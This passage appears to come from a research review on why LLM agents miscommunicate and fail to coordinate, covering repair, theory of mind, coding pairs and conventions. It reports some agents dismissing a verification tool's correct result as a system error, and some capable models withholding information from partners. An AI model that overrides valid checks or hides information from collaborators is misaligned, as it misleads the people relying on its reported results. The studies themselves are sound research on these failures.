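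| Task | Success before repair instructions | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing pictures | 80% | 88% |
| Filling a grid | 73% | 80% |
| Following a map | 55% | 68% |
| Describing tangrams | 34% | 46% |
| All four | 60.5% | 70.5% |

In one grid conversation, a checking tool correctly reported one remaining difference. Both agents insisted that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed "an error in the verification system". This is entrenchment on a very small scale, because the agents had confirmed each other's reading and then used their agreement to dismiss the only evidence against it. In a tangram conversation, an agent submitted a sequence, learned that two of the figures were wrong, tried something else, and then resubmitted the original sequence.

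Failure to use feedback of this sort was the clearest difference between failed and successful conversations, appearing in 78.5% of the failed ones and 21.5% of the successful ones. Vague or ambiguous messages differed less, appearing in 63% and 42%. Pairs that had not finished by turn 12 had a 37% chance of ever finishing, and those still unfinished by turn 20 had a 19% chance. Hernandez and Wilson suggest that misalignment compounds as the conversation goes on. That is plausible, but these percentages can't establish it because harder puzzles also take longer.

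They then added repair instructions to both agents' prompts, telling them to treat a first interpretation as a hypothesis, trust tool results over intuition, ask a targeted question when something was unclear, and change strategy after two failures. In 200 new conversations, the agents succeeded more often on all four tasks. The overall rise is statistically significant (p = 0.019), but with 50 conversations per task, the change on each individual task is not.

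OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so these success rates are a poor guide to what current systems would do. GPT-4o also judged which cases were failures, and the agents had to read screenshots, so some of their trouble came from poor image recognition. PARLEY has no condition in which one agent gets all the information, so it can't separate the effect of having to talk from the difficulty of the task as cleanly as the split-view studies do.

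### How common misreading is among other failures

A larger study of transcripts suggests that open clashes of interpretation are rare. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In these debates, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and answer again. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and general knowledge, and the agents ran on models with publicly available weights. Language models labelled each debate with every kind of failure they found in it.

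| Failure | Debates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agents interpret the task or its terms differently | 98 | 3% |
| An agent misreads the question | 351 | 11% |
| The group agrees too early | 1,913 | 60% |
| A wrong framing survives a correction or a rival framing | 1,993 | 62% |

Misread questions and clashes of interpretation were also among the easier errors to recover from. Pitre and colleagues compared the failures with 500 successful debates and found that 91% of the successes also contained at least one error. But a wrong framing survived correction in only 8% of the successes, against 60% of the failures. Some of that difference follows from how success is defined, since a debate that fixes its framing is much more likely to reach the right answer. The labelling prompts for the two groups also differed. Even so, a gap this large suggests that failed correction is a bigger problem than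 the initial misunderstanding.

The 3% figure probably understates the risk in working systems. Debaters usually receive the same question, so they have fewer chances to misread each other than a planner and the agent that carries out its plan. Labellers also miss any clashes that don't appear in the transcript.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference to the failure rate, whereas letting agents look up evidence cut it from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of multi-step questions. New information seems to help a group that has settled on the wrong framing more than additional agents do.

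### A missing habit or a missing ability?

One explanation for these results is that agents can repair misunderstandings but seldom try to. If so, better instructions should help a lot. The alternative is that agents often can't tell that something has gone wrong, or can't work out what. In that case, agents told to check for misunderstandings will still miss the problem.

Some 2026 evidence favours habit as the explanation. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and another a manual with entries for up to 64 codes, and limited their messages to 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the agent with the code spoke first, opening with the question, two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family answered all 100 cases correctly. When the procedure instead sent as much of the manual as would fit, regardless of the code, they answered 74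 correctly.

A small model from Google's Gemma 4 family did not benefit from the procedure that began with a question, getting 35 cases right with it and 37 without the question. The model left the code out of 32 of 50 exchanges, so giving it a turn for questions did not ensure that it asked any.

An agent can also misread a message that it receives in full. Chu and Shen compressed a 1,024-entry manual to fit entirely in one message, and the larger Qwen model still got 3 of 25 cases wrong. With eight times as much room to reason before answering, it got all 25 right. An apparent misreading can therefore result from too little computation, which more conversation would not necessarily fix.

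Evidence from a public forum also points to habit, though weakly. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post, and found a follow-up in only 1.8% of the episodes in which someone seemed to challenge a post. The study identified challenges by their wording, and GPT-5.4 confirmed only 22% of a sample it re-examined, so many of the posts may not have needed a repair. But GPT-5.4 also judged that 73% of a set of follow-ups rejected by the wording test were genuine repairs, which suggests that follow-ups, though rare, often did correct something.

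The best evidence that agents lack this ability comes from a harder task. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested 15 models, seven of them frontier models, on building a structure from coloured blocks. Three agents each see one side of the finished structure and give instructions to a fourth, which sees only the blocks placed so far. The builder can ask for clarification, and it chooses from moves that a program has already verified as useful, so success depends mostly on the agents giving directions. Models that reasoned better did not reliably coordinate better, and clearer messages from individual agents did not guarantee success. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) also concludes that current agents do not reliably combine what each has observed.

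These findings fit poorly with gpt-5's very small losses in the two-agent puzzles. The number of speakers may explain some of the difference. An agent with two fellow directors has to work out what the builder still needs after hearing from both of them, while an agent with a single partner can often get by with describing everything it sees. People find this hard too. Nath and colleagues point to one group that needed 23 turns to settle a single action in a human version of the block puzzle.

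Agents may also fail to share information even when they understand the goal and would lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found this in several capable models by automating requests and replies separately to see which was failing. An instruction to ask more questions will not do much if the partner doesn't answer them. A small reward for sharing improved cooperation in the models that withheld information, while explicit protocols doubled the performance of models that had trouble carrying out the task.

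On balance, habit explains a good part of the loss in two-agent puzzles, but the experiments do not support the view that prompting is enough to fix it. More than half of the loss remained under Sun and colleagues' rules, and three in ten of Hernandez and Wilson's conversations failed even with repair instructions. The stronger models in the two-agent studies lost much less, but there is little evidence on whether the same rules would reduce their remaining errors.

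Agents seem most likely to repair a misunderstanding when something visibly contradicts them, as gemini-2.5-flash's objection did, but the PARLEY transcripts show that they can fail even then. When a misreading makes sense, nothing prompts them to question it. An agent can follow an instruction to ask a question, but it has to consider what its partner might be assuming in order to choose one that would expose the mismatch.

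## Can a language-model agent keep track of what another agent knows?

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what someone else knows and believes, including beliefs that differ from one's own. Psychologists often test it with a false-belief story. Suppose the driver sees a parcel in bay 2 and leaves to recharge. While it is away, the dispatcher has the parcel moved to bay 3. Where will the driver look when it comes back? Someone who tracks only the parcel will say bay 3, but the right answer is bay 2, because the driver did not see the move.

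Besides answering that question correctly, the dispatcher has to notice, without being asked, that the driver is about to go to the wrong bay, and warn the driver. *Position* (2024) distinguishes literal theory of mind, which is predicting what another agent believes or will do, from functional theory of mind, which is acting well on such a prediction. It argues that existing benchmarks measure the literal ability even though the functional one usually matters more. A test question also reveals that somebody's belief is relevant, which the agent has to realise for itself in ordinary work.

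### Answering questions about beliefs

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested models on 40 false-belief tasks. Each task included control stories in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get every version right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble recognising social blunders.

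Critics suspected the models were completing a familiar kind of story. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories that reversed the right answer, such as putting popcorn in a transparent bag labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 still predicted that a person looking at the bag would expect chocolate.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), such criticism led researchers to write balanced questions that could not have been in the training data. On one such test, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B scored only slightly above chance. Both models date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current systems. *ToMAS* (Ishfaq and Melo, 2026) cites work in which models scored above 80% on understanding a shared environment but below 40% on questions about what a partner knew.

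### Acting on beliefs

*Position* tested literal and functional theory of mind with simple matrix games, in which each player picks an option and a table gives the payoffs. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent facing a partner that always plays rock shows literal theory of mind if it predicts rock, and functional theory of mind if it plays paper. Models could do well on either measure and badly on the other, even with very simple partners. Ishfaq and Melo cite a more extreme result from simulated physical tasks, where frontier models could report a partner's beliefs and still score 0% on the hardest problems that required using them.

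Hidden-profile tasks test something closer to the dispatcher's problem. Suppose three agents must choose between two loading docks. Dock A has two advantages, which all three agents know. Dock B has three, but each agent knows only a different one of them. Each agent therefore prefers A, although their combined information favours B by three to two. If they only announce their preferences, they will immediately agree on the worse dock.

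Social psychologists have used such tasks since 1985. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that human groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one member knows. These groups also chose correctly less often than groups in which everyone had all the facts. *Consilience* reports that groups of language models repeat many of these failures. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares the scores of groups with those of a single agent that has every fact, as the split-view studies did with pairs.

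These tasks are not a pure measure of theory of mind, though. An agent that recited everything in its context would do its part without representing anyone else's knowledge. And an agent that understands perfectly well what its partners lack may keep quiet anyway, as some capable models did in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*

Newer models differ enormously in whether they help each other without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) counted how often agents coordinated through a shared store in simulated worlds:

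| Model | Worlds in which the agents coordinated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-5-nano | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 50 |

General capability does not explain this ordering, since one of OpenAI's smallest models coordinated almost every time and Google's larger model never did. The rates may also be unstable, since GPT-5.4-mini coordinated in only 7 of 28 worlds in a second set of runs. A model that never uses the store may still be able to work out what its partner needs, so these results probably reflect habits more than ability.

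### Two programmers, one codebase

The most detailed evidence on how agents use what they know about a partner comes from programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start with the same code and each has to add a different feature. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the features could coexist, but the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks.

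Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can read the description of only its own feature. The agents can message each other at any time, and a message appears in the recipient's context at the recipient's next step. When both have finished, a program merges their changes, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the comparison condition, one agent adds both features.

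| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 62% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 | 73% |

The reported success rate for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs is about 25%, roughly half their solo rate, though the counts in the table give 28% and 26%. The drop from the solo rate was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

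In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten, so the difficulty of dividing a job probably doesn't fully explain the agents' results. Even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to send messages, but this hardly helped. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 20.4% of the tasks when they could send messages and 13.9% when they couldn't. After the more forgiving merge, they solved 27.9% either way. None of the five models did significantly better with messages. Talking seems to have mainly prevented conflicts that software could resolve afterwards.

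One pair of agents had to add two options to the same function in Jinja2, a library for generating text from templates. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. One agent said the option for distinguishing upper and lower case should be off by default, but the other later listed it as on. Neither noticed the contradiction, and the task failed. Khatua and colleagues describe this as spatial coordination without semantic coordination, meaning that the agents agreed on where to write but not on what the code should do.

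Pairs that avoided merge conflicts asked fewer questions relative to the number of plans they sent. Agents that are already in trouble tend to ask more, so this correlation doesn't show that asking is useless, and it doesn't necessarily contradict the puzzles in which telling agents to ask a question helped. Early planning looked more clearly useful. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise.

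To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent acted as if its partner were not doing the work it had announced | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent did not do what it had promised, or promised something its partner could not check | 32% |
| Communication | Agents did not get plans, questions or answers across | 26% |

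With only 50 runs, the true share of expectation failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, so the ranking is uncertain.

In one failed run, agent A told agent B that it had renamed a function from `edit_file` to `edit_files` and that the function now handled several files. B replied that it would continue "based on the current state I see", which still contained `edit_file`. The two were working separately, so B's copy could not have shown A's change. B nevertheless treated its own copy as the code they both had, and wrote its feature for a single file name. The merged program then passed B's feature a list of names and stopped with a file-not-found error. B had the information it needed but did not use it to update its picture of what A was working with.

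Khatua and colleagues suggest another possible reason for these failures. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them. An agent working on a separate copy of the code can't verify what its partner says it has changed, so it may understand the claim and still not rely on it.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, can also lose half its solo performance when it works in a pair. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 47 of the tasks. One agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair working under rules enforced by software solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 is too small to mean much, but the second pair's result suggests that the loss isn't inevitable. Du and colleagues also judged 183 of the 652 tasks to be broken. On the other 469, the strongest previously released system of two equal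 agents solved 59%. Even if all the GPT-5 pairs' successes had been among those 469, they would have solved no more than 39% of them, so removing the broken tasks doesn't explain the whole improvement.

### How a wrong model of the partner defeats repair

In the earlier example, the parcel moved while the driver was recharging. The move is in the dispatcher's context but not in the driver's, and the dispatcher wrongly assumes that the driver has heard about it.

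1. The dispatcher says "collect the parcel" without naming the bay, because it sees no need to repeat something the driver knows.
2. The driver remembers bay 2. The instruction makes complete sense to it, so it has no reason to ask anything.
3. It replies "on my way". The dispatcher takes the lack of a question as a sign that the driver knows about bay 3.
4. The dispatcher doesn't object, so the driver becomes more confident in bay 2.

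The dispatcher's mistake in the third step is easy to express as a Bayesian update. Say it starts out 90% sure that the driver knows about the move, and expects a driver that didn't know to ask 80% of the time. After one reply without a question, its confidence should rise to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 98%.

If the dispatcher treats each further reply as fresh evidence that the driver knows the parcel has moved, it will be more than 99.9% sure after three. But a driver that doesn't know about the move wouldn't know to ask about it, so the lack of questions is no evidence, and the dispatcher should still be only 90% sure. Both agents grow more confident as they talk, without disagreeing.

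*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) includes such cases under "deficient theory of mind", and notes that an agent may not realise what it should ask, or whom. Even when an agent does ask, its partner may not reply. In one CooperBench run, an agent asked its partner which of two approaches it preferred and never got an answer. Both agents carried on, possibly with incompatible assumptions.

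*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different version of the problem, in which some pairs of coding agents agreed on a correct joint design, but each then left the other to merge the code.

The dispatcher could avoid this by naming the bay even though it thinks the driver knows. The driver could also expose the mistake without suspecting one, by replying "on my way to bay 2". Neither needs an accurate model of the other to do this, as long as each allows for its model being wrong.

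### Weak theory of mind or missing context?

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types, grouped under poorly specified tasks, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They link misalignment to weak theory of mind, because agents fail to work out what information their partners need. They also argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better base models will not be enough and that even sophisticated agents can fail in a badly designed organisation. The two claims are slightly at odds, since a model with better theory of mind would be a better base model.

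Misalignment covers much more than mistakes about what a partner knows. It makes up 32.3% of failures in the breakdown in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026). Withholding information accounts for 0.8% of failures, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%, and failing to ask for clarification for 6.8%, which together is less than a third of misalignment failures. Other types of misalignment, such as drifting away from the task, can affect an agent working alone.

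Ishfaq and Melo tested the diagnosis more directly by re-examining the transcripts that Cemri and colleagues had published. They looked for cases in which an agent acted without accounting for something its partner knew, believed or intended, and the transcript made clear what it should have done instead. Of 242 transcripts labelled as misalignment, only 39 (16%) met their criteria. They had already excluded another 258 because the "partner" was only a program that ran code and had no beliefs to track.

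The criteria are strict, so some of the rejected transcripts may well involve weak theory of mind. The accepted ones are also open to dispute. In one, an agent wrote the hour for a scheduled job as a clock time, though the scheduler required a whole number from 0 to 23, and a testing agent failed to check the format. Ishfaq and Melo count this as a failure to account for what the first agent believed, but a tester that didn't know the scheduler's rules would have made the same mistake. Of the 39 cases, 28 come from a single system running GPT-4o, so the 16% may not hold for other models.

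If agents fail mainly because they lack context, giving them that context should prevent most failures. Mediratta and colleagues came close to testing this. As in CooperBench, each of their tasks gives two coding agents separate requests. In "contradictory" tasks, the requests call for changes to the same code that clash unless someone designs a joint solution. In "complementary" tasks, the two changes have to work together through a shared interface. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks and three open-weight models on 155.

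| Share of tasks solved | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two agents, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Two agents that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
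| The same, with the partner's request supplied | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

Neither telling agents that they had a partner nor letting them talk made much difference. Giving agents their partner's request raised Opus 4.8's score on contradictory tasks from 20% to 56%, closing 36 points of the 42-point gap between a messaging pair and a single agent. For the open models, it closed two thirds of the gap.

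This is good evidence that missing context matters a great deal, but it isn't a clean test, because the agents that received the partner's request were also told to solve both problems together. Each could have written the whole solution itself, with little need to model the other.

The two explanations also overlap, because weak theory of mind may be one reason the context was missing. The agents could exchange messages, so one that considered what its partner was missing might have sent its full request at the start. Weak theory of mind can't be the only reason, since Mediratta and colleagues found that agents often discussed the right topics but read the messages too late or never, or agreed on a design and failed to carry it out.

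Extra context can even make things worse when an agent draws the wrong conclusion from it about its partner. In another condition, agents took turns editing the same code, and some could also see a history of their partner's edits. Those agents overwrote their partner's work in 30% of hand-offs, compared with 15% for agents that saw only the current code. The transcripts suggest that they often checked the earlier edits against their own request and replaced them as failed attempts at it. Agents without the history sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it. The agents with the history didn't know what their partner had been asked to do, but they could see that someone had made the changes deliberately. They don't seem to have considered that the changes might have had a different purpose.

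## What happens when differently trained systems follow different conventions?

An agent can know exactly what its partner is working on and still misread its messages if the two follow different conventions. A convention is an arbitrary way of saying or doing something that works only if both sides follow it, like driving on the left or writing the row before the column. In the warehouse, the conflicting conventions came from the agents' instructions, but training can also produce conventions that nobody designed. The clearest examples come from game-playing systems older than today's language models.

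### Secret signals in a card game

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players try to complete five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum score of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints from one another. A hint can only point out which of a player's cards have a certain colour or number, and each hint uses a token from a limited shared supply.

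Developers often train agents for such games through self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and training reinforces whatever raises the joint score. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that can result, in which a hint of "blue" means that the partner should play the first card from the left. The choice of blue is arbitrary. The copies happened to start treating the hint that way and training reinforced it because it earned points, so another training run might settle on red.

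Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much different conventions matter in Hanabi. They used the strongest training method for the game at the time to train 12 agents that differed only in their random starting points and the layout of their neural networks. The agents averaged about 24 points with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Three wrong plays end the game, so a few misreadings like this can ruin the score.

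### How Other-Play removes arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary choices. They introduce it with a simpler game, in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking. If both pick the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together can settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Strangers can't tell the nine apart, so if they choose among them they match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They can both identify the tenth lever, though, and score 0.9 by picking it.

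Self-play looks for the strategies that maximise J(π₁, π₂), the average score when the first player uses strategy π₁ and the second uses π₂. Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping some of the nine equal levers, and E_φ is the average over all such relabellings. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. Each agent sees its own shuffled version of the game during training, so one agent's blue may be the other's red. The rule "blue means play the leftmost card" then fails most of the time and never takes hold. Rules that treat all colours alike can survive, such as using any colour hint to tell a partner to keep a card.

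| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether a card is safe to play or discard. This ties its play more closely to facts about the cards. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play, and the two together removed most of the gap. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained on both, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent.

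Other-Play can only remove the conventions that its designers know to be arbitrary. One of the agents that Hu and colleagues trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are shuffled. In three-player Hanabi, according to *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves but 17.36 with agents from other runs. That paper's own method, which begins with agents that use no conventions, leaves a much smaller gap. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the agents look for suitable relabellings themselves instead of receiving a list.

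The developers also have to agree to use Other-Play, which is itself a convention, but they may not need to agree on much else. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents for another cooperative game, Yokai, using 22 versions of the code. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played badly even with their own partners. The remaining agents averaged 4.85 with partners from a different version and 4.89 with separately trained partners from the same version. The result comes from only one game, but it suggests that small engineering differences matter far less than what the training rewards.

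If developers trained the warehouse agents this way, numbering each agent's rows from a randomly chosen end, the driver would go to the wrong cell half the time when told "(2,3)". A description that doesn't depend on the numbering, such as "two rows in from the loading door", would always work. Its extra length is a small disadvantage, like the tenth lever's slightly lower reward.

### Where language models' defaults differ

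Language models learn from human text, so unlike the Hanabi agents, they begin with a common language. But human text contains several conventions for the same thing, and each model has to fall back on one when a message doesn't specify. Row numbering is one example. A distance of 5 could be in metres or feet, and 03/04 could be in March or April. One agent may report a job as done when it has written the code, while another waits until the tests pass. If a planner says the driver "could check the next aisle", the driver may treat this as an order or a suggestion.

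Researchers have hardly measured most of these differences. Davidson and colleagues' maze experiments provide a small example involving "done". Agents had to use a set phrase to announce that they had finished, and Cohere's command-a sometimes used it too early, after wrongly concluding that the pair had succeeded. Its partner would have had no reason to doubt the phrase, since both agents had received the same definition of it.

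There is much more evidence on expressions of confidence. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 expressions, ten times each. The models agreed on the order of the expressions, and nearly all gave the same values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", which averaged about 51, against 37 in earlier studies of people. People also disagree about that word: some put it near zero and others near 50. Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher values than people do.

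A gap like this matters when it changes what the receiver does. Suppose the driver is instructed to make a trip only when the chance of finding the parcel is above 40%. The message "it's possible that the parcel is in bay 3" will then send it out if it interprets "possible" as the models do on average, but keep it at its dock if it interprets the word as humans do on average.

Petridis and colleagues then had the models explain each answer. Individual models became more consistent across attempts, but the differences between models grew. More careful reasoning therefore might not bring two models' readings closer together, and could even make each model's reading more stable. In another test, each model chose a word for a number and later turned that word back into a number. Most models did this sensibly, but a few did no better than chance.

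These tests used words without any message around them. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) instead had ten models judge how confident a speaker was in a particular statement. The models' own knowledge affected their answers. Petridis and colleagues, summarising this result, say that models tend to read the same expression as more confident when they believe the statement, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) also finds that the probability attached to a phrase varies with the model and the set of questions.

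This bias could turn a disagreement about facts into a misreading. If the dispatcher says the parcel is "probably" in bay 3 and the driver already doubts it, the driver may conclude that the dispatcher is less sure than it is and give its evidence too little weight. Two copies of one model would be less likely to have this problem because they usually start with the same beliefs. Sending "80%" instead of "probably" would remove most of the ambiguity, although the dispatcher could still be wrong to be 80% sure.

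### Can agents form a convention as they talk?

Agents that start with different defaults could in principle settle on a common one during the conversation. People do this quickly. In a repeated reference game, one player describes a picture so that a partner can pick it out of a set, and the same pictures recur over many rounds. The descriptions get shorter and the wording stabilises, so a player might begin with "the one that looks like someone skating with one leg out" and end up saying just "the skater".

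*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) tested five models on such a game, with four similar pictures that each came up six times. When interpreting recorded human descriptions, GPT-4 became more accurate as the game went on, almost as people do. When giving the descriptions, none of the models became more efficient without being told to, and GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages over time. These three shortened their messages somewhat when told to, but kept introducing new words, so the listener had to interpret each description afresh. They shortened their descriptions and kept the wording stable only after the researchers gave them detailed instructions that would make little sense outside this game.

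Newer models still don't do this the way people do. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 agents and mixed pairs over five rounds with ten abstract figures.

| Pair | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Words per description, first and last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 → 6 |
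| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | 58 → 56 |
| One person, one GPT-5 agent | 54% | about 70% | about 30 in the last round |

The GPT-5 pairs were more accurate than the human pairs, so long messages are not a problem in themselves. The mixed pairs did much worse than either. People mostly described the figures by analogy, whereas GPT-5 relied heavily on geometric details such as triangles and angles. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short analogies. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs, but their accuracy improved only slightly and remained well below that of human pairs, so copying the human style did not lead GPT-5 to see the figures as people do.

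Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested whether pairs of GPT-5 agents reach an agreement on wording. They compared real partners' descriptions with those of agents from different pairs who had described the same figure at a similar stage of their own games. If partners settle on wording together, they should share more words than agents who never talked. Human partners did share more words, but the GPT-5 agents' wording overlapped almost completely whether or not they had talked, so the match came from their common training.

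Jones and colleagues argue that their GPT-5 pairs were building real conventions because their accuracy started low. The two findings can be reconciled because Wang and colleagues tested wording, and an agent can learn from feedback which figure a familiar description refers to without agreeing on any new words. Jones and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, while Wang and colleagues used a high one, at which pairs succeeded in 95% of rounds.

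Two copies of a model may communicate well largely because they already describe things the same way. With an agent from another developer, a model would have to work out a common vocabulary during the conversation, which these models do poorly. Additional training can improve this. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), models rewarded during training for both success and short messages learned to shorten their descriptions with human partners. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) improved models' performance in reference games by training them on ordinary human conversations.

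### Do mixed pairs do worse?

All this suggests that two different models should do worse together than two copies of the same model. Researchers testing this have to allow for differences in ability, since a mixed pair can score lower than two copies of its stronger model just because its other model is weaker. A better benchmark is the average of the scores each model gets when paired with a copy of itself. If clashing conventions hurt performance, mixed pairs should score below that average.

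Sun and colleagues tested three mixed pairs on their 32 split-view tasks. Each pair combined a strong model with gpt-4.1-nano, which averaged only 0.35 when paired with a copy of itself.

| Strong model | Two copies of it | Midpoint with gpt-4.1-nano | Mixed pair, strong model opens | Mixed pair, gpt-4.1-nano opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
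| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Every mixed pair scored above the midpoint and closer to the stronger model, the opposite of what the simple prediction implies. A capable agent can apparently make up for some of its partner's mistakes, perhaps by asking for what the partner left out and checking what it said. Replacing one of two gpt-5 agents with the weaker model still lowered the score by about 0.2 points. The pair with two OpenAI models gained the least over its midpoint, so there is no sign that sharing a developer helped, although one pair isn't enough to tell. Sun and colleagues present these results only as showing that the pattern can occur.

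Davidson and colleagues' maze results are less clear-cut. A mixed pair usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. But gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of themselves than with each other, as the simple prediction suggests. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger gpt-4.1, yet did well with gemini-2.5-flash, a model from its own family. Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly better with gemini-2.5-flash and with gpt-4.1 than either of those models did with its own copy, though the margins were within the statistical uncertainty.

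In the mazes, the score also depended on which agent spoke first. When o3 worked with gpt-4.1-mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened and 0.62 if gpt-4.1-mini did. The transcripts suggest this is because gpt-4.1-mini adopts o3's coordinate scheme when o3 opens, while o3 partly imitates gpt-4.1-mini's loose format when the order is reversed. In that case o3 still proposes coordinates, but it stops trying to establish the whole map and plans only the next few moves. The agents therefore tend to converge on whichever convention came first, even if it is the worse of the two.

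Sun and colleagues found no such pattern. Which model opened made almost no difference for two of their pairs, and the gpt-5 pair did better when the weaker model opened. Many of their tasks don't involve coordinates, so the opening message may have mattered less. The advice to let the stronger model open is therefore best supported for tasks that need a common reference frame.

A difference in conventions seems to cause problems, but usually smaller ones than a difference in ability does. None of these experiments cleanly measures the effect of conventions. That would require testing several pairs of equally capable models from different developers, on tasks where researchers had already established which conventions the models would use.

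### Twelve pairs and one program

In *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, a Designer and a Programmer, to write "a mathematical game of Fibonacci" in C. They tried 12 combinations of seven open models, five with the same model in both roles and seven with different models, and let each pair exchange messages up to 10,000 times. The results might seem to favour pairing identical models.

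| Outcome | Same model in both roles | Different models |
|---|---|---|
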